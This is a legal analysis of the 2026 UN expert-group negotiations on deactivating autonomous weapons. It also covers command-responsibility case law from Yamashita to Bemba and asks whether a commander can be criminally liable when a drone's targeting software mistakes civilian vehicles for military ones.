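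Governments disagreed about whether states would have to take all four measures. A machine-generated transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records much of the argument. Israel wanted the list to begin with the words "can include, where appropriate", so that states could choose measures to suit the circumstances. Canada also denied that states were already obliged to take the measures, or had to take all of them. Their view has some merit, because an interceptor that flies for ten seconds may not need a recall function.

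The ICRC disagreed and said that all the measures were necessary, although their details would vary. It pointed out that two of them, apparently including deactivation, already contained the word "can". They required that a user be able to act, but not necessarily that the user do so. Pakistan preferred compulsory wording but offered a compromise: "If we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either."

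States also disagreed over a related proposal that people remain able to act on their judgements throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway answered that people would need to be able to apply their judgement to the weapon only at the points where the law requires one, not control it constantly.

Singapore rightly objects that a crew may have no time to abort a single shot. The objection is much weaker against suspending a function than against aborting an engagement, because the crew can usually switch off automatic mode between attacks.

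Norway, Nigeria and others also wanted to restore a limit on the number of engagements, which the chair had dropped when he revised the text. Norway called it "a very practical way" to keep a weapon's results in line with what its commander intended. Such a limit would force a pause even if nobody had noticed an anomaly. In the snow, 37.5% of the vehicles that the software labelled as tanks were trucks. At that rate, a drone allowed 16 attacks would hit six trucks on average, while one that needed new permission after four would hit one or two before a person had to decide whether to continue. The pause would help only if that person checked what the drone had hit.

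### From the July draft to the adopted report

The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists a draft report of 7 July, a revision of 3 September and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Officially, the group adopted the final report by consensus on 4 September. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock" that day, and according to Human Rights Watch the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

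The deactivation measure probably survived into the final report, but the evidence is indirect. Human Rights Watch does not list it among the deletions. According to United Nations transcripts, the chair presented the 3 September revision and mentioned splitting one of the measures in two but no change to deactivation, and the next day Türkiye referred to paragraph 36(d) as the measure on mission parameters. That measure had been third on the July list, just before deactivation, so the split would have moved deactivation to 36(e), unless someone removed it that night. Public accounts of the final report do not quote the clause, so they do not show whether it still allows self-destruction as an alternative to deactivation by a person.

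Türkiye also listed six paragraphs in which states "must" do something, and paragraph 36 was not among them. The list was not exhaustive, but the omission suggests that paragraph 36 still uses a weaker verb than "must" for deactivation. Türkiye added that it understood "must" to reflect only each state's existing obligations, so even that wording would create no new duty.

According to the ICRC, the July draft required states to ensure that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets were adequately predictable and reliable, and called for weapons to be traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text omits all four properties, along with references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons. The final text also narrows the applicable law from international law in general to the law of war.

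Removing the reliability requirement matters for suspension because software that mislabels 30% of trucks in snow would probably fail such a requirement even before the weapon hit anything. The chair acknowledged that some delegations did not consider these words agreed legal terms with a shared meaning. This is a serious objection, since the ICRC's summary does not define "adequately" reliable, but governments could have defined the term instead of deleting it.

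According to the chair's later presentation in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This could support a demand to find out how the software performs in snow, but an army can understand that a weapon is unreliable and still use it.

Removing design and development from the text also affects suspension, because soldiers can't easily add an abort function to a drone built without one. A rule about use could still forbid them to launch it, but by then the army would have bought the drone and might have nothing else to send.

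The clause on investigating incidents may also have become weaker. On 3 September the chair said he had reduced one of the last paragraphs to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". He was probably referring to this clause, whose December version required "internal mechanisms" for investigations.

Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, cites a Washington Post report that diplomats from the two countries led the cuts during the last 15 hours. The newspaper's anonymous sources described a closed meeting to which each country brought about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many as other delegations. Neither government responded to the newspaper's questions.

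Austria complained on the record that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. This supports the newspaper's account of the timing. The chair's 3 September revision also still contained the disputed words on reliability, so they must have been deleted later. The evidence that the United States and Russia led the effort is fairly good, but it does not establish which of them asked for each deletion.

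The chair himself had made some cuts earlier. He removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" could have weakened states' existing obligations.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

In November the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report. JURIST reported that they gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They postponed deciding whether it would be legally binding until the drafting is finished.

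The United States wanted voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. It had told a preparatory meeting in September that human control was important but that each state should choose its own methods. Both governments could therefore accept that a weapon needs an off switch, as the United States already does in a Pentagon directive, without accepting a treaty that requires one.

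Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states seeking a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters during the conference, though JURIST describes them as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. In September Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the treaty's 128 members. That is a majority of the members, but the consensus rule requires more than a majority.

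The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument. It had called the July draft a strong basis for negotiations but wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting all others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The second addition would rule out targeting a bus that carries soldiers, which is a lawful target only while it is used that way and may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes it. Neither addition would specify when an operator should stop a weapon that had begun to confuse buses with tanks.

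### An ability to stop and a rule for using it

Suppose two armies buy the same drone, which has a working abort function. The first army orders its operators to ground every drone after six false labels in 100. The second trains its operators to use the abort function but never tells them when to do so. When it snows and the software mislabels 30 trucks in 100, the first army grounds its drones. The second army's operators hesitate, and a drone destroys a truck full of farm workers.

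Both armies would meet a requirement to be able to deactivate their weapons. Article 57 might not have stopped the second army's attack either, because its operators may not have known that the truck was civilian. A rule for suspending weapons would also be useless without a working abort function, so a complete duty has to require both the rule and the function.

During the debate, Pakistan drew a similar distinction between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is an ability to act. It argued that a diligent commander should not be able to satisfy the rules with a weapon she has no means of restraining. The second army has the opposite problem, because its commander can restrain the drones at any time but nobody has decided under what conditions she should.

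The guidance clause in the December draft could fill this gap. It is partly meant to prevent unintended engagements, and instructions that never mention stopping the weapon would serve that purpose badly. But a government could argue that the clause lets each army decide what its instructions contain, and that "should" does not require any instructions at all, which is hard to refute under the current wording.

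The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, comes slightly closer to specifying when a system should be suspended. It calls for safeguards that let armed forces respond when a system shows unintended behaviour, for example by disengaging or deactivating it. The wording closely follows the Pentagon's "governable" principle. The declaration also covers military AI other than weapons, so it would include an analysis program that passes bad targets to a launcher.

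Even so, the declaration calls for an ability to respond but does not define unintended behaviour, specify who must act on it, or set conditions for using the system again. It is also not legally binding, so a government that endorsed it and then ignored it would break a political promise but would not, for that reason alone, break international law. Lawyers could cite it as evidence of what governments consider good practice. It is much weaker evidence of customary law, because customary law depends on states believing they are legally obliged to act, and the endorsing governments deliberately chose a non-binding form.

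The expert group could close the gap in 2027 or 2028 with one sentence requiring each state's guidance to include a standing suspension procedure for every autonomous weapon. Governments would not have to agree on numerical thresholds, and the ICRC noted that the existing measures set no precise ones either. Some armies would worry that an enemy who learned what triggers a suspension could cause one deliberately. The instrument could require the procedure but let each army keep its contents secret, although other governments would then find it hard to check whether the procedure was adequate.

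## The Bemba case and the commander's duty to prevent crimes

Even if a future treaty required every army to have a standing suspension procedure, a commander who ignored the requirement would not automatically be committing a crime. International courts use the doctrine of command responsibility to punish officers for failing to deal with their subordinates' crimes. The subordinates in the leading cases were people who murdered, raped, looted or shelled a town, so these cases do not settle whether a weapon can count as a subordinate. But in several of them, judges had to decide how to assess a commander who had no working system for learning about crimes or stopping them.

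### What a prosecutor has to prove

Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains the duty to suspend attacks, set out the commander's basic duty to prevent breaches. Under Article 86, superiors remain responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have led them to that conclusion, and did not take "all feasible measures within their power" to prevent or repress it. Article 87 requires states to make commanders prevent and report breaches and ensure that their troops know the rules. A commander who learns that her troops are about to commit a breach must "initiate such steps as are necessary" to prevent it.

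Article 87 comes closest to imposing a duty to organise a unit so that crimes are less likely, but its duties fall primarily on states, and it does not define a crime. Article 86 covers both criminal and disciplinary responsibility, so a superior at fault under it may face only discipline.

Judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the UN created in 1993, divided command responsibility into three elements: a superior-subordinate relationship, knowledge of the crime, and a failure to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch quotes these elements in a digest of the tribunal's rulings. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), also requires a link between the commander's failure and the crime.

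| Element | Additional Protocol I, Article 86 | ICTY Statute, Article 7(3) | Rome Statute, Article 28(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Superior and subordinate | Superior and subordinate; judges require effective control | Military commander with effective control of the forces |
| Knowledge | Knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude | Knew or had reason to know | Knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" |
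| Failure | Did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress | Did not take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish | Did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, repress or refer to the authorities |
| Link to the crime | None stated | None stated | The crimes were "a result of" the failure to exercise control properly |

Effective control means the "material ability to prevent and punish" crimes, according to Crimes of War's summary of an early ICTY judgment. Rank alone does not prove it, since a general whose orders nobody obeys does not have effective control. A militia leader with no official rank may have it.

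ICTY appeals judges also explained the words "necessary and reasonable". Their rulings are extracted in *General v. specific obligations*, a page from the IRMCT, which took over the tribunal's remaining work. Necessary measures are those appropriate for showing that a superior genuinely tried to prevent or punish the crime, and reasonable measures are those within the superior's material powers. The measures required in a given case are a question of evidence, not law, so there is no fixed list of systems that every commander must have. A prosecutor has to prove from the facts that a particular commander needed a particular measure.

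### How the ICC convicted Bemba

Jean-Pierre Bemba led the MLC, a Congolese political movement with its own army. In October 2002 his troops entered the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president, Ange-Félix Patassé, put down a rebellion. They stayed until March 2003. In March 2016, an ICC trial chamber convicted Bemba, as the troops' commander, of the murder, rape and pillage they had committed. It later sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

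The ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018) lists eight steps Bemba took in response to the reports of crimes. Among other things, he set up an inquiry in the first days of the operation, gave a speech to his troops, and sent two further missions to collect evidence. A court-martial tried some of the soldiers. He also wrote to the UN's representative in the country and to FIDH, a human rights federation that had investigated the crimes, and offered to work with them.

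The trial judges considered these measures inadequate. The first inquiry led to the trial of only seven soldiers, for looting minor items and small sums of money. Its investigators did not question suspects about murder or pursue reports of rape. The second mission dealt only with pillage in one town. During the third, armed MLC soldiers moved among the people being interviewed. The judges also concluded that Bemba mainly wanted to protect the MLC's image.

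They then said he could have trained his troops in the law of war and supervised them adequately, investigated crimes properly, given clearer orders, moved troops away from civilians, removed guilty officers, and shared information with the local authorities. He could also have withdrawn his forces sooner, since he first considered withdrawing in November 2002 but waited until March 2003. Training and supervision are the measures most like a standing procedure, because a commander has to arrange them before anyone commits a crime.

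### Why three judges acquitted him

On 8 June 2018, the appeals chamber acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. The majority found that some of the crimes fell outside the charges, which left one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillage. It then overturned the conviction for these as well, because the trial judges had made serious errors in finding that Bemba failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures.

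The majority's main concern was hindsight. A court that knows which crimes took place can always think of something that might have stopped them, and the majority held that comparing the crimes with a list of such measures does not show that a commander acted unreasonably. A trial chamber has to identify what the commander should have done "in concreto", meaning in the actual situation. It has to show that the measure was available and that a reasonably diligent commander in comparable circumstances would have taken it. The majority considered findings about what someone might theoretically have done unfair to the accused, partly because they are "very difficult to disprove".

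According to the majority, commanders may also weigh a measure's benefits against its drawbacks, including its effect on current or planned operations. They may choose the least disruptive measure that they can reasonably expect to prevent or repress the crimes. A commander therefore does not have to withdraw a whole brigade if she can reasonably expect that arresting three soldiers will be enough.

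The redeployment of troops shows why the majority objected to the trial chamber's list. The majority held that the trial judges should not have relied on this measure, because the prosecution had not told Bemba in the charges that he should have moved his soldiers away from civilians. Bemba said that if he had known, he would have argued that moving his soldiers was impossible or would have exposed them to friendly fire, since they were fighting as part of a larger force. A prosecutor who wants to blame a commander for lacking a procedure would likewise have to include that allegation in the charges, so that the commander can respond.

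The majority also held that when a commander sets up an independent inquiry, its failings do not count against him unless they were serious, he knew about them, he could correct them, and he had the authority to do so. It thought the trial judges had ignored how hard it was for Bemba to investigate crimes in a foreign country from a distance. It also faulted them for giving no approximate number of crimes, reasoning that measures too weak to stop 500 crimes might have been enough to stop 20.

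This ruling is narrower than the acquittal might suggest. The majority had "concerns" about the findings that Bemba controlled the troops and knew of their crimes, but it did not decide either point or whether his failures had caused the crimes. One of the three judges in the majority, Chile Eboe-Osuji, agreed with the reasoning only "in essence" and wrote separately. The majority identified seven errors, none of which was the trial chamber's view of training or supervision. The case therefore does not establish that poor training is irrelevant, but it does require a court to explain why better training was necessary and reasonable for that commander at that time.

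### What the dissenting judges replied

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański* would have upheld the conviction. The two judges agreed that a court must consider the commander's actual circumstances, but did not see why asking what he *should* have done was any less hypothetical than asking what he *could* have done, since both questions require a court to imagine measures that nobody took.

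They are right that a case about a failure to act always involves a hypothetical. But the majority's distinction has some value, because "could" requires only that a measure was possible, while "should" requires a reason to choose it given the information available at the time. Bemba could have withdrawn his troops on any day of the operation. A court would need to show what he knew by December, and why a less drastic step was not enough, to say that he should have withdrawn them by then.

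The dissenters' stronger argument is that the trial judges had already given such reasons. The trial judges had found that some soldiers received little or no training, that the MLC had distributed its code of conduct unevenly, and that at least one high-ranking officer on the operation either had no training in the code or did not know it. Bemba did nothing to correct this. These findings are about specific gaps in Bemba's force, and the majority did not explain what was wrong with them. It also did not assess for itself which measures were necessary, although it had criticised the trial judges for failing to do this properly.

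Monageng and Hofmański were also unconvinced that distance had prevented Bemba from investigating. The majority relied on a witness who said the first inquiry included people from the Central African Republic because they knew the language and could help the Congolese members contact residents. The two judges took this as evidence that Bemba could overcome the difficulty, which is the more natural reading of the testimony.

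The dissenting judges thought it irrelevant who was to blame for the inquiries' failings. In their view, a commander fails in his duty if a measure produces poor results and he does not try others available to him. This standard is demanding, but it fits the purpose of the rule better than the majority's test. A commander who sets up a complaints hotline and never checks whether anyone answers it has done little to prevent crimes, yet under the majority's test he might escape blame because he did not know the hotline had failed.

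The dissenters also rejected the comparison between 500 crimes and 20. They cited evidence of between 500 and 815 reported victims of rape and murder, and the trial judges had treated the proven crimes as only a portion of the total. The majority comes close to using hindsight itself, because a commander has to respond to the reports that reach him at the time and cannot know which 20 crimes a prosecutor will be able to prove years later.

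The judges disagreed partly about how much an appeals court should defer to the trial chamber's findings. The trial chamber had heard 77 witnesses over almost four years, and the dissenters thought its findings should stand unless no reasonable court could have made them. The majority was willing to overturn any finding that "can reasonably be called into doubt". An appeals chamber with different judges could therefore have accepted everything the majority said about hindsight and still upheld the conviction.

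### The link between the failure and the crime

Lawyers and judges have interpreted the words "as a result of" in Article 28 in at least four ways. The prosecution argued on appeal that the commander's failure need not have caused the crimes. Monageng and Hofmański disagreed, because of the wording and because criminal law should not punish people for crimes to which they have no connection. But judges at earlier stages of the case disagreed about how strong the connection must be. The pre-trial judges asked whether the failure increased the risk of the crimes. One trial judge, Sylvia Steiner, required a "high probability" that proper control would have prevented them, while another, Kuniko Ozaki, asked whether the crimes were reasonably foreseeable.

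The trial chamber avoided choosing by finding that Bemba's case met an even stricter test. It found that the crimes would not have happened, or not in the same way, if he had acted properly. The appeals majority did not address the question.

The choice of test matters when a procedure is missing, because procedures usually reduce a risk without removing it. In a made-up example, guards at a prison post beat a prisoner on ten nights out of 100 when nobody disciplines them, and on four when someone does. The lack of discipline makes a beating two and a half times as likely, which satisfies the test of increased risk. But if discipline prevents six of every ten beatings, the chance that it would have prevented any particular one is only 60%. That is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt that discipline would have prevented the beating, and arguably short of a high probability.

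Timing is another difficulty, since failing to punish a crime cannot cause that crime. The pre-trial judges answered that it can cause later crimes, because soldiers who see that nobody is punished are more likely to offend again. The dissenters found this convincing. A commander who has no way of removing violent guards may therefore be responsible for a second beating even if she could not have prevented the first.

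The ICTY's Statute has no "result of" requirement, and its judges did not require proof of causation. The ICTY could convict a commander for failing to punish a crime that she had no chance to prevent. Its rulings on missing systems are therefore only a partial guide to what the ICC would decide.

### Commanders blamed for missing systems

The best-known early case is that of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. An American military commission tried him in 1945 for failing to control troops who had murdered and abused civilians and prisoners on a large scale. According to the law report in the Legal Tools database, the prosecution argued that he knew or must have known of the crimes, or did not take the steps required to find out.

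Yamashita replied that his communications were faulty and that the American advance left him no time to investigate. According to an account of the trial on the history site PHDN, the prosecution answered that he had not made an adequate effort to find out what his troops were doing, and that "it was his duty to know." The commission convicted him and sentenced him to death, reasoning that a commander may be criminally liable when murder and rape are widespread and he makes no effective attempt to discover and control them.

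The US Supreme Court let Yamashita's conviction stand in 1946. According to an extract in the ICRC's *United States, In re Yamashita*, the court found that he had "an affirmative duty" to take measures within his power and appropriate in the circumstances. But the court was deciding whether the commission had the authority to try him, not whether the evidence proved his guilt. In a dissent quoted by PHDN, Justice Wiley Rutledge complained that nobody could tell whether Yamashita's crime was knowingly letting his troops continue or negligently failing to discover what they were doing. The case is therefore a weak precedent for punishing a commander for not having a reporting system. The commission clearly held it against Yamashita that he made no effort to find out, but it may also have believed that he knew.

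The Tokyo tribunal, which tried Japan's wartime leaders, was clearer about what a commander must do once he knows of crimes. A digest by the Case Matrix Network quotes its ruling that "the mere issue of routine orders" does not discharge an army commander's duty. He must take steps that will prevent further war crimes and "satisfy himself that such orders are being carried out". The tribunal applied this to General Heitaro Kimura, who had taken no disciplinary action against troops committing atrocities. It also convicted Koki Hirota, a former foreign minister, who had relied on assurances he knew were worthless and had not pressed the cabinet to act.

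The duty to check that orders are working is closer to what the *Bemba* dissenters wanted than to the majority's test. It is a duty to *prevent thereafter*, so it arises after the commander has learned that something is wrong. According to an ICTY ruling in the same digest, other military courts of the period counted it against commanders if they failed to secure reports on whether operations had complied with the law. They too treated this failure as one factor among several, not as a crime in itself.

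The case most relevant to suspension is that of Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general whose forces shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik on 6 December 1991 while attacking Srdj, a nearby hill. Strugar had plenty of warning. His forces had shelled the Old Town in October and November, and international monitors had written to him about it. One of his subordinates, Admiral Jokic, had investigated the November shelling and asked for two officers to be removed from one of the units he suspected, but they were not. Jokic had already written in an October order that orders "were not getting through to those ultimately carrying them out".

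At about 7 a.m. on the day of the attack, Strugar learned that European monitors had protested about the shelling. The ICTY trial judges found that he knew from this that his artillery was probably shelling the Old Town again, and that he should have issued an immediate, explicit order to protect it. There was no evidence that he did. He later ordered a ceasefire for 11:15, but the order did not reach all the artillery, and some mortars kept firing. The infantry attack also continued, so the Croatian defenders fired back, and the Yugoslav guns soon resumed. Firing continued until after 3 p.m.

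The judges, whom the Case Matrix Network quotes, then considered what would have followed if Strugar had ordered a stop at 7 a.m. They concluded that his failure to ensure that all the attacking units received and obeyed such an order "alone, would have been sufficient" for liability. This conclusion is the strongest support in these cases for the view that a stop order is not enough without a working means of delivering it. But the conviction did not depend on it, because the judges had already decided that he gave no such order. They were also discussing a man who already knew that his forces were probably committing a crime, and did not say that a general with unreliable communications is guilty before he has any sign of trouble.

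An order also has to be clear enough to follow. In a later case about the Rwandan genocide, judges considered Mathieu Ngirumpatse, a politician with authority over a militia that was murdering Tutsi civilians. He told his audience that "killers should stop killing". The judges found this unreasonably ambiguous and held that he should have named the militia and told it to stop massacring Tutsis immediately. By the same reasoning, a general instruction to "use good judgement" is weak evidence that a commander tried to prevent a specific kind of crime she already knew about.

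### Courts that refused to punish the gap alone

The ICTY's *Čelebići* case concerned a Bosnian prison camp where guards killed and tortured Serb detainees in 1992. The prosecution argued that a superior has reason to know of a crime if he lacks information only because he neglected his duty to obtain it. The ICTY (2001) rejected this argument on appeal. It held that neglecting a duty to acquire knowledge is not a separate offence under its Statute. A superior is liable only for failing to prevent or punish crimes, and only if he had information that put him on notice of them.

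The information does not have to be detailed. The judges gave the example of a commander who hears that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or have been drinking before a mission. He need not know whom they will attack. Crimes of War reports that the trial judges had also said a superior must not be "wilfully blind". So a commander who tells her staff to keep complaints from her cannot rely on her ignorance, but one who never thought to create a complaints system may be able to.

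The trial judges in the case of Sefer Halilović, a senior officer in the Bosnian army, distinguished a general obligation to prevent crimes from a specific obligation to prevent a particular one. This suggested that a commander might breach the general duty, for example by neglecting training or discipline, without being criminally liable for it. Lawyers could easily overstate the decision by citing it as authority that general failings do not count.

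But the appeals judges rejected the distinction in 2007. According to the IRMCT extracts, they called it "artificial" and said it created "a confusing and unhelpful dichotomy". The only test is whether the superior failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures. Halilović remained acquitted for other reasons. Under this ruling, a commander without a procedure cannot have the evidence dismissed merely because it concerns a general failing, but the prosecutor must still prove every element, including her knowledge, and has no easier offence to charge instead.

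The appeals judges repeated this the following year in the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, and added that the general duty of commanders to take such measures is well rooted in customary law. His trial had also raised the question of what a superior is guilty of. The trial judges gave him two years in prison instead of the 18 the prosecution wanted (Meloni 2007). The prosecution complained that they had treated his crime as a failure to do his duty, and not as a form of liability for what his soldiers did. If the trial judges were right, a commander's guilt is mostly about her own neglect, so her failure to organise the unit matters more to the case against her. She would still be guilty only if a subordinate had committed a crime. The appeals judges acquitted Orić without resolving the dispute about the sentence.

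Failing to prevent a crime is also different from helping to commit it. A case note, *The Judgment of the International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia* (2006), discusses the finding that Strugar's failure to prevent or punish the shelling did not make him guilty of aiding and abetting it. A prosecutor therefore can't avoid proving the elements of command responsibility just by arguing that the lack of a system assisted the soldiers who exploited it.

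### "Had reason to know" and "should have known"

Under the ICTY's "had reason to know" standard, a court asks what information the commander had, while under the Rome Statute's "should have known" standard, it can also ask what information she ought to have obtained. ICC pre-trial judges adopted this reading of the Statute in Bemba's case in 2009, holding that a commander must take active steps to learn what her troops are doing, whether or not information was already available to her.

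This reading fits the wording. "Should have known" commonly describes negligence, and the Statute sets a higher threshold for civilian superiors, who must have known or "consciously disregarded" information about the crimes. If military commanders also had to have the information already, the two standards would be closer than the drafters seem to have intended.

However, whether the two standards differ materially is still an open question. The judges asked the lawyers about this before the 2018 appeal, but the majority decided the case without answering. The trial chamber had found that Bemba actually knew of the crimes, so it did not need to rely on what he should have known. His case is therefore weak authority on how much a commander must do to inform herself.

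There are also good reasons not to read the standard too broadly. The Statute ties it to "the circumstances at the time", and the appeals majority stressed that Article 28 is not a form of strict liability. Suppose a careful reporting system would have taken two days to inform a captain of a murder, and the only other murder took place the morning after the first. The lack of such a system does not show that she should have known about the first murder in time to prevent the second.

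### When a missing procedure counts

In a hypothetical case under these rules, a captain's company guards prisoners at four posts. She has never told the guards to report injuries, and only she may take a guard off duty. At the most distant post, a sergeant sees two guards drinking but cannot reach her for permission to take them off duty. The two guards then beat a prisoner to death.

If the captain had heard about two earlier beatings at the post, the missing procedure is good evidence that she failed to prevent this one. She knew of the danger and could have issued a one-line order letting sergeants remove drunk guards. The *Strugar* judges' remarks support this argument, because she left her unit without a reliable way to stop people she knew to be dangerous.

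At the ICC, the prosecutor would have to describe the missing order in the charges and show that a reasonably diligent captain would have issued it. The link to the death is strong because the sergeant wanted to act and could not. It would be much weaker if he had been drinking with the guards, because he might not have acted even with the authority to do so. The captain would have a good defence if she had replaced the guards involved in the earlier beatings and could reasonably have expected that to be enough, even though it failed.

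If the captain had heard nothing about violence, the missing procedure matters mainly to whether she should have known. Under *Čelebići* she would probably be acquitted, unless she had deliberately avoided finding out or had other information that put her on notice, such as reports of drunkenness. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor could argue that anyone guarding prisoners in wartime must arrange to hear about injuries, and that even a weekly report would have revealed any earlier beatings. If there were no earlier beatings, a reporting system would have revealed nothing, and her failure to create one would prove poor management but not that she should have known.

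In a third version, the captain has the same defective arrangements, but the guards stay sober and nobody is hurt. She has committed no crime under any of these rules because no subordinate has committed one. The same would be true if a guard accidentally fired his rifle and killed a prisoner, since such an accident is not normally a war crime. National military law can be stricter, and an American captain could still be charged with dereliction.

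## Whether a weapon's failure can make its commander a criminal

Suppose a major commands a unit of autonomous drones that search a valley for enemy rocket launchers mounted on lorries. One operator watches four drones on video and can call off an attack if he notices a mistake in time. In testing, the drones picked the wrong target one time in 100.

On Monday a drone selects a farmer's crane lorry, and the operator stops the attack. On Wednesday another drone destroys an empty cattle lorry. The drones have now made two errors in 40 target selections. The operator reports both errors, and the major reads his reports. She has no standing suspension procedure and launches the drones again on Friday without new limits. One of them destroys a minibus while the operator is watching a different screen, and seven villagers die.

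As of May 2025, prosecutors had brought no war-crimes cases over autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting systems, according to *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025).

Command responsibility, the obvious charge, requires a crime by a subordinate, and nobody in the major's unit meant to attack a minibus. The prosecutor would have to argue that the drone was the subordinate, show that the operator committed a crime, or charge the major for her own decision to launch.

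### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that an autonomous weapon can be a subordinate. They write about cyber weapons such as Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. A commander can give such a weapon orders, monitor it, change its instructions and withdraw it, much as she can with a soldier. Soldiers who make their own decisions within their orders are still subordinates, and Buchan and Tsagourias think the same is true of the weapon, unless it goes rogue and pursues a goal outside its orders.

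They also have to explain how a machine could commit a crime. One of their answers is that a weapon can have knowledge, because it can recognise a circumstance and predict what its attack will destroy. They prefer to argue that command responsibility requires only a wrongful act by the subordinate, such as targeting civilians, and not a guilty mind. If a mentally impaired soldier kills civilians, they argue, he may not be culpable, but a commander who failed to prevent the killing is still liable. They regard the doctrine as punishing the commander's own neglect, so the subordinate's guilt matters less.

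They write that earlier misidentifications, in training or in the field, can mean that a commander should have known more would follow. If nobody can fix the defect immediately, the commander has to withdraw the weapon until it is safe to use. If they are right, the major could be criminally liable.

Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects the comparison between weapons and subordinates. Additional Protocol I describes a commander's duties towards members of the armed forces and "other persons under their control", and a drone is not a person. Being able to limit where and when a drone operates does not make it a subordinate, because a commander can do the same with any weapon, such as a howitzer. Some of the signs of effective control that the ICC looks for, such as the power to promote or discipline, apply only to people.

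Spadaro's strongest argument is about punishment. Effective control includes the ability to punish crimes or refer them to the authorities, but the major cannot discipline a drone or send it for trial. She can have it reprogrammed, though Spadaro does not think this serves the usual purposes of punishment, such as retribution and deterrence.

She also answers the point about the impaired soldier by arguing that such an excuse applies, in exceptional circumstances, to someone who could normally form criminal intent, which a machine never can. In her view, the subordinate's crime must be complete, including the guilty mind.

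Spadaro has the better reading of the current law. Another problem with the opposing view is that, even without the requirement of a guilty mind, it is hard to say what wrongful act the drone committed. A soldier who honestly mistakes a minibus for a rocket launcher does not commit a war crime, so his commander is not liable for one. If a drone's mistake counted as a crime, the major could go to prison for an error that would have been innocent if a soldier had made it. One could argue for a new rule that treats drones' mistakes more strictly, on the grounds that an army can correct faulty software more reliably than human eyesight.

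Spadaro doubts that a new rule would be wise. She fears that whoever was supposedly in control would always be liable, which would violate the principle that nobody should be punished without fault. This concern is serious for a commander whose weapon fails without warning, but less persuasive for the major, who had read two reports.

### When the operator has committed a crime

Command responsibility applies as usual if a human subordinate uses the weapon to commit a crime. In the original incident, the operator probably committed none, because he did not see the minibus. He might have committed one if he had seen the passengers clearly, had time to abort, and let the drone continue.

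Even if a commander has a guilty mind, the prosecutor must still show that doing nothing can be a crime. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out that the war crimes of unlawful attack are defined as acts, not failures to act. *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023) examines whether failing to stop the weapon can count as committing the crime. The commander would need to have had a legal duty to act and the capacity to do so. The duty to suspend an attack on an apparent civilian target could be that legal duty, and a working abort function could give the commander the capacity to act.

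The Protocol supports this theory, since it requires states to repress grave breaches (the violations it treats as most serious) that result "from a failure to act when under a duty to do so". The Rome Statute offers less support because, as Bo and colleagues note, its drafters could not agree on a general rule about omissions. If the drone had no abort function, the operator could not have acted, which is one reason the 2023 article calls for a treaty obligation to ensure human control.

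The operator's guilt would not automatically make the major guilty. The prosecutor must show that she knew or should have known that he was committing or about to commit a crime. She learned from Monday's and Wednesday's reports that the software made mistakes, but not that her operator would knowingly let one happen. The case against her would be much stronger if she had heard that he had done so before.

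A first malfunction may not be a crime by anyone, but Spadaro thinks it puts both the operator and the superior on notice. The superior may then even have to stand the weapon down until someone has reprogrammed it. But even on this view, the superior is liable only if the operator later commits a crime with the required state of mind. An operator who relaunches a drone because his superior assured him it was safe may not have that state of mind.

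Now suppose that the operator wrote both errors in his log and told nobody. On Friday he launched the drones anyway, aware that they might well hit another civilian vehicle. The major knew nothing. The result depends on whether it is enough for the operator to have been reckless. The ICTY accepted recklessness, while many scholars think the Rome Statute generally excludes it. The two courts also have different standards for commanders:

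| Question | ICTY law | Rome Statute, if it excludes recklessness |
|---|---|---|
| Did the operator commit a crime? | Probably, because he was reckless | Probably not, because he did not intend to hit civilians |
| Did the major have the required knowledge? | No, because she had no information that put her on notice | Possibly, because she should have known |
| Is she liable? | No | No, because no subordinate committed a crime |

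The major avoids conviction in both cases, for opposite reasons. A national court could convict her if its law required only recklessness for the operator and applied a "should have known" standard to the commander.

The operator also risks being blamed simply because he was closest to the weapon. Bo (2025) cites studies of aviation cases in which responsibility stayed focused on the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. The operator in the original incident missed the minibus partly because someone had given him four drones to watch.

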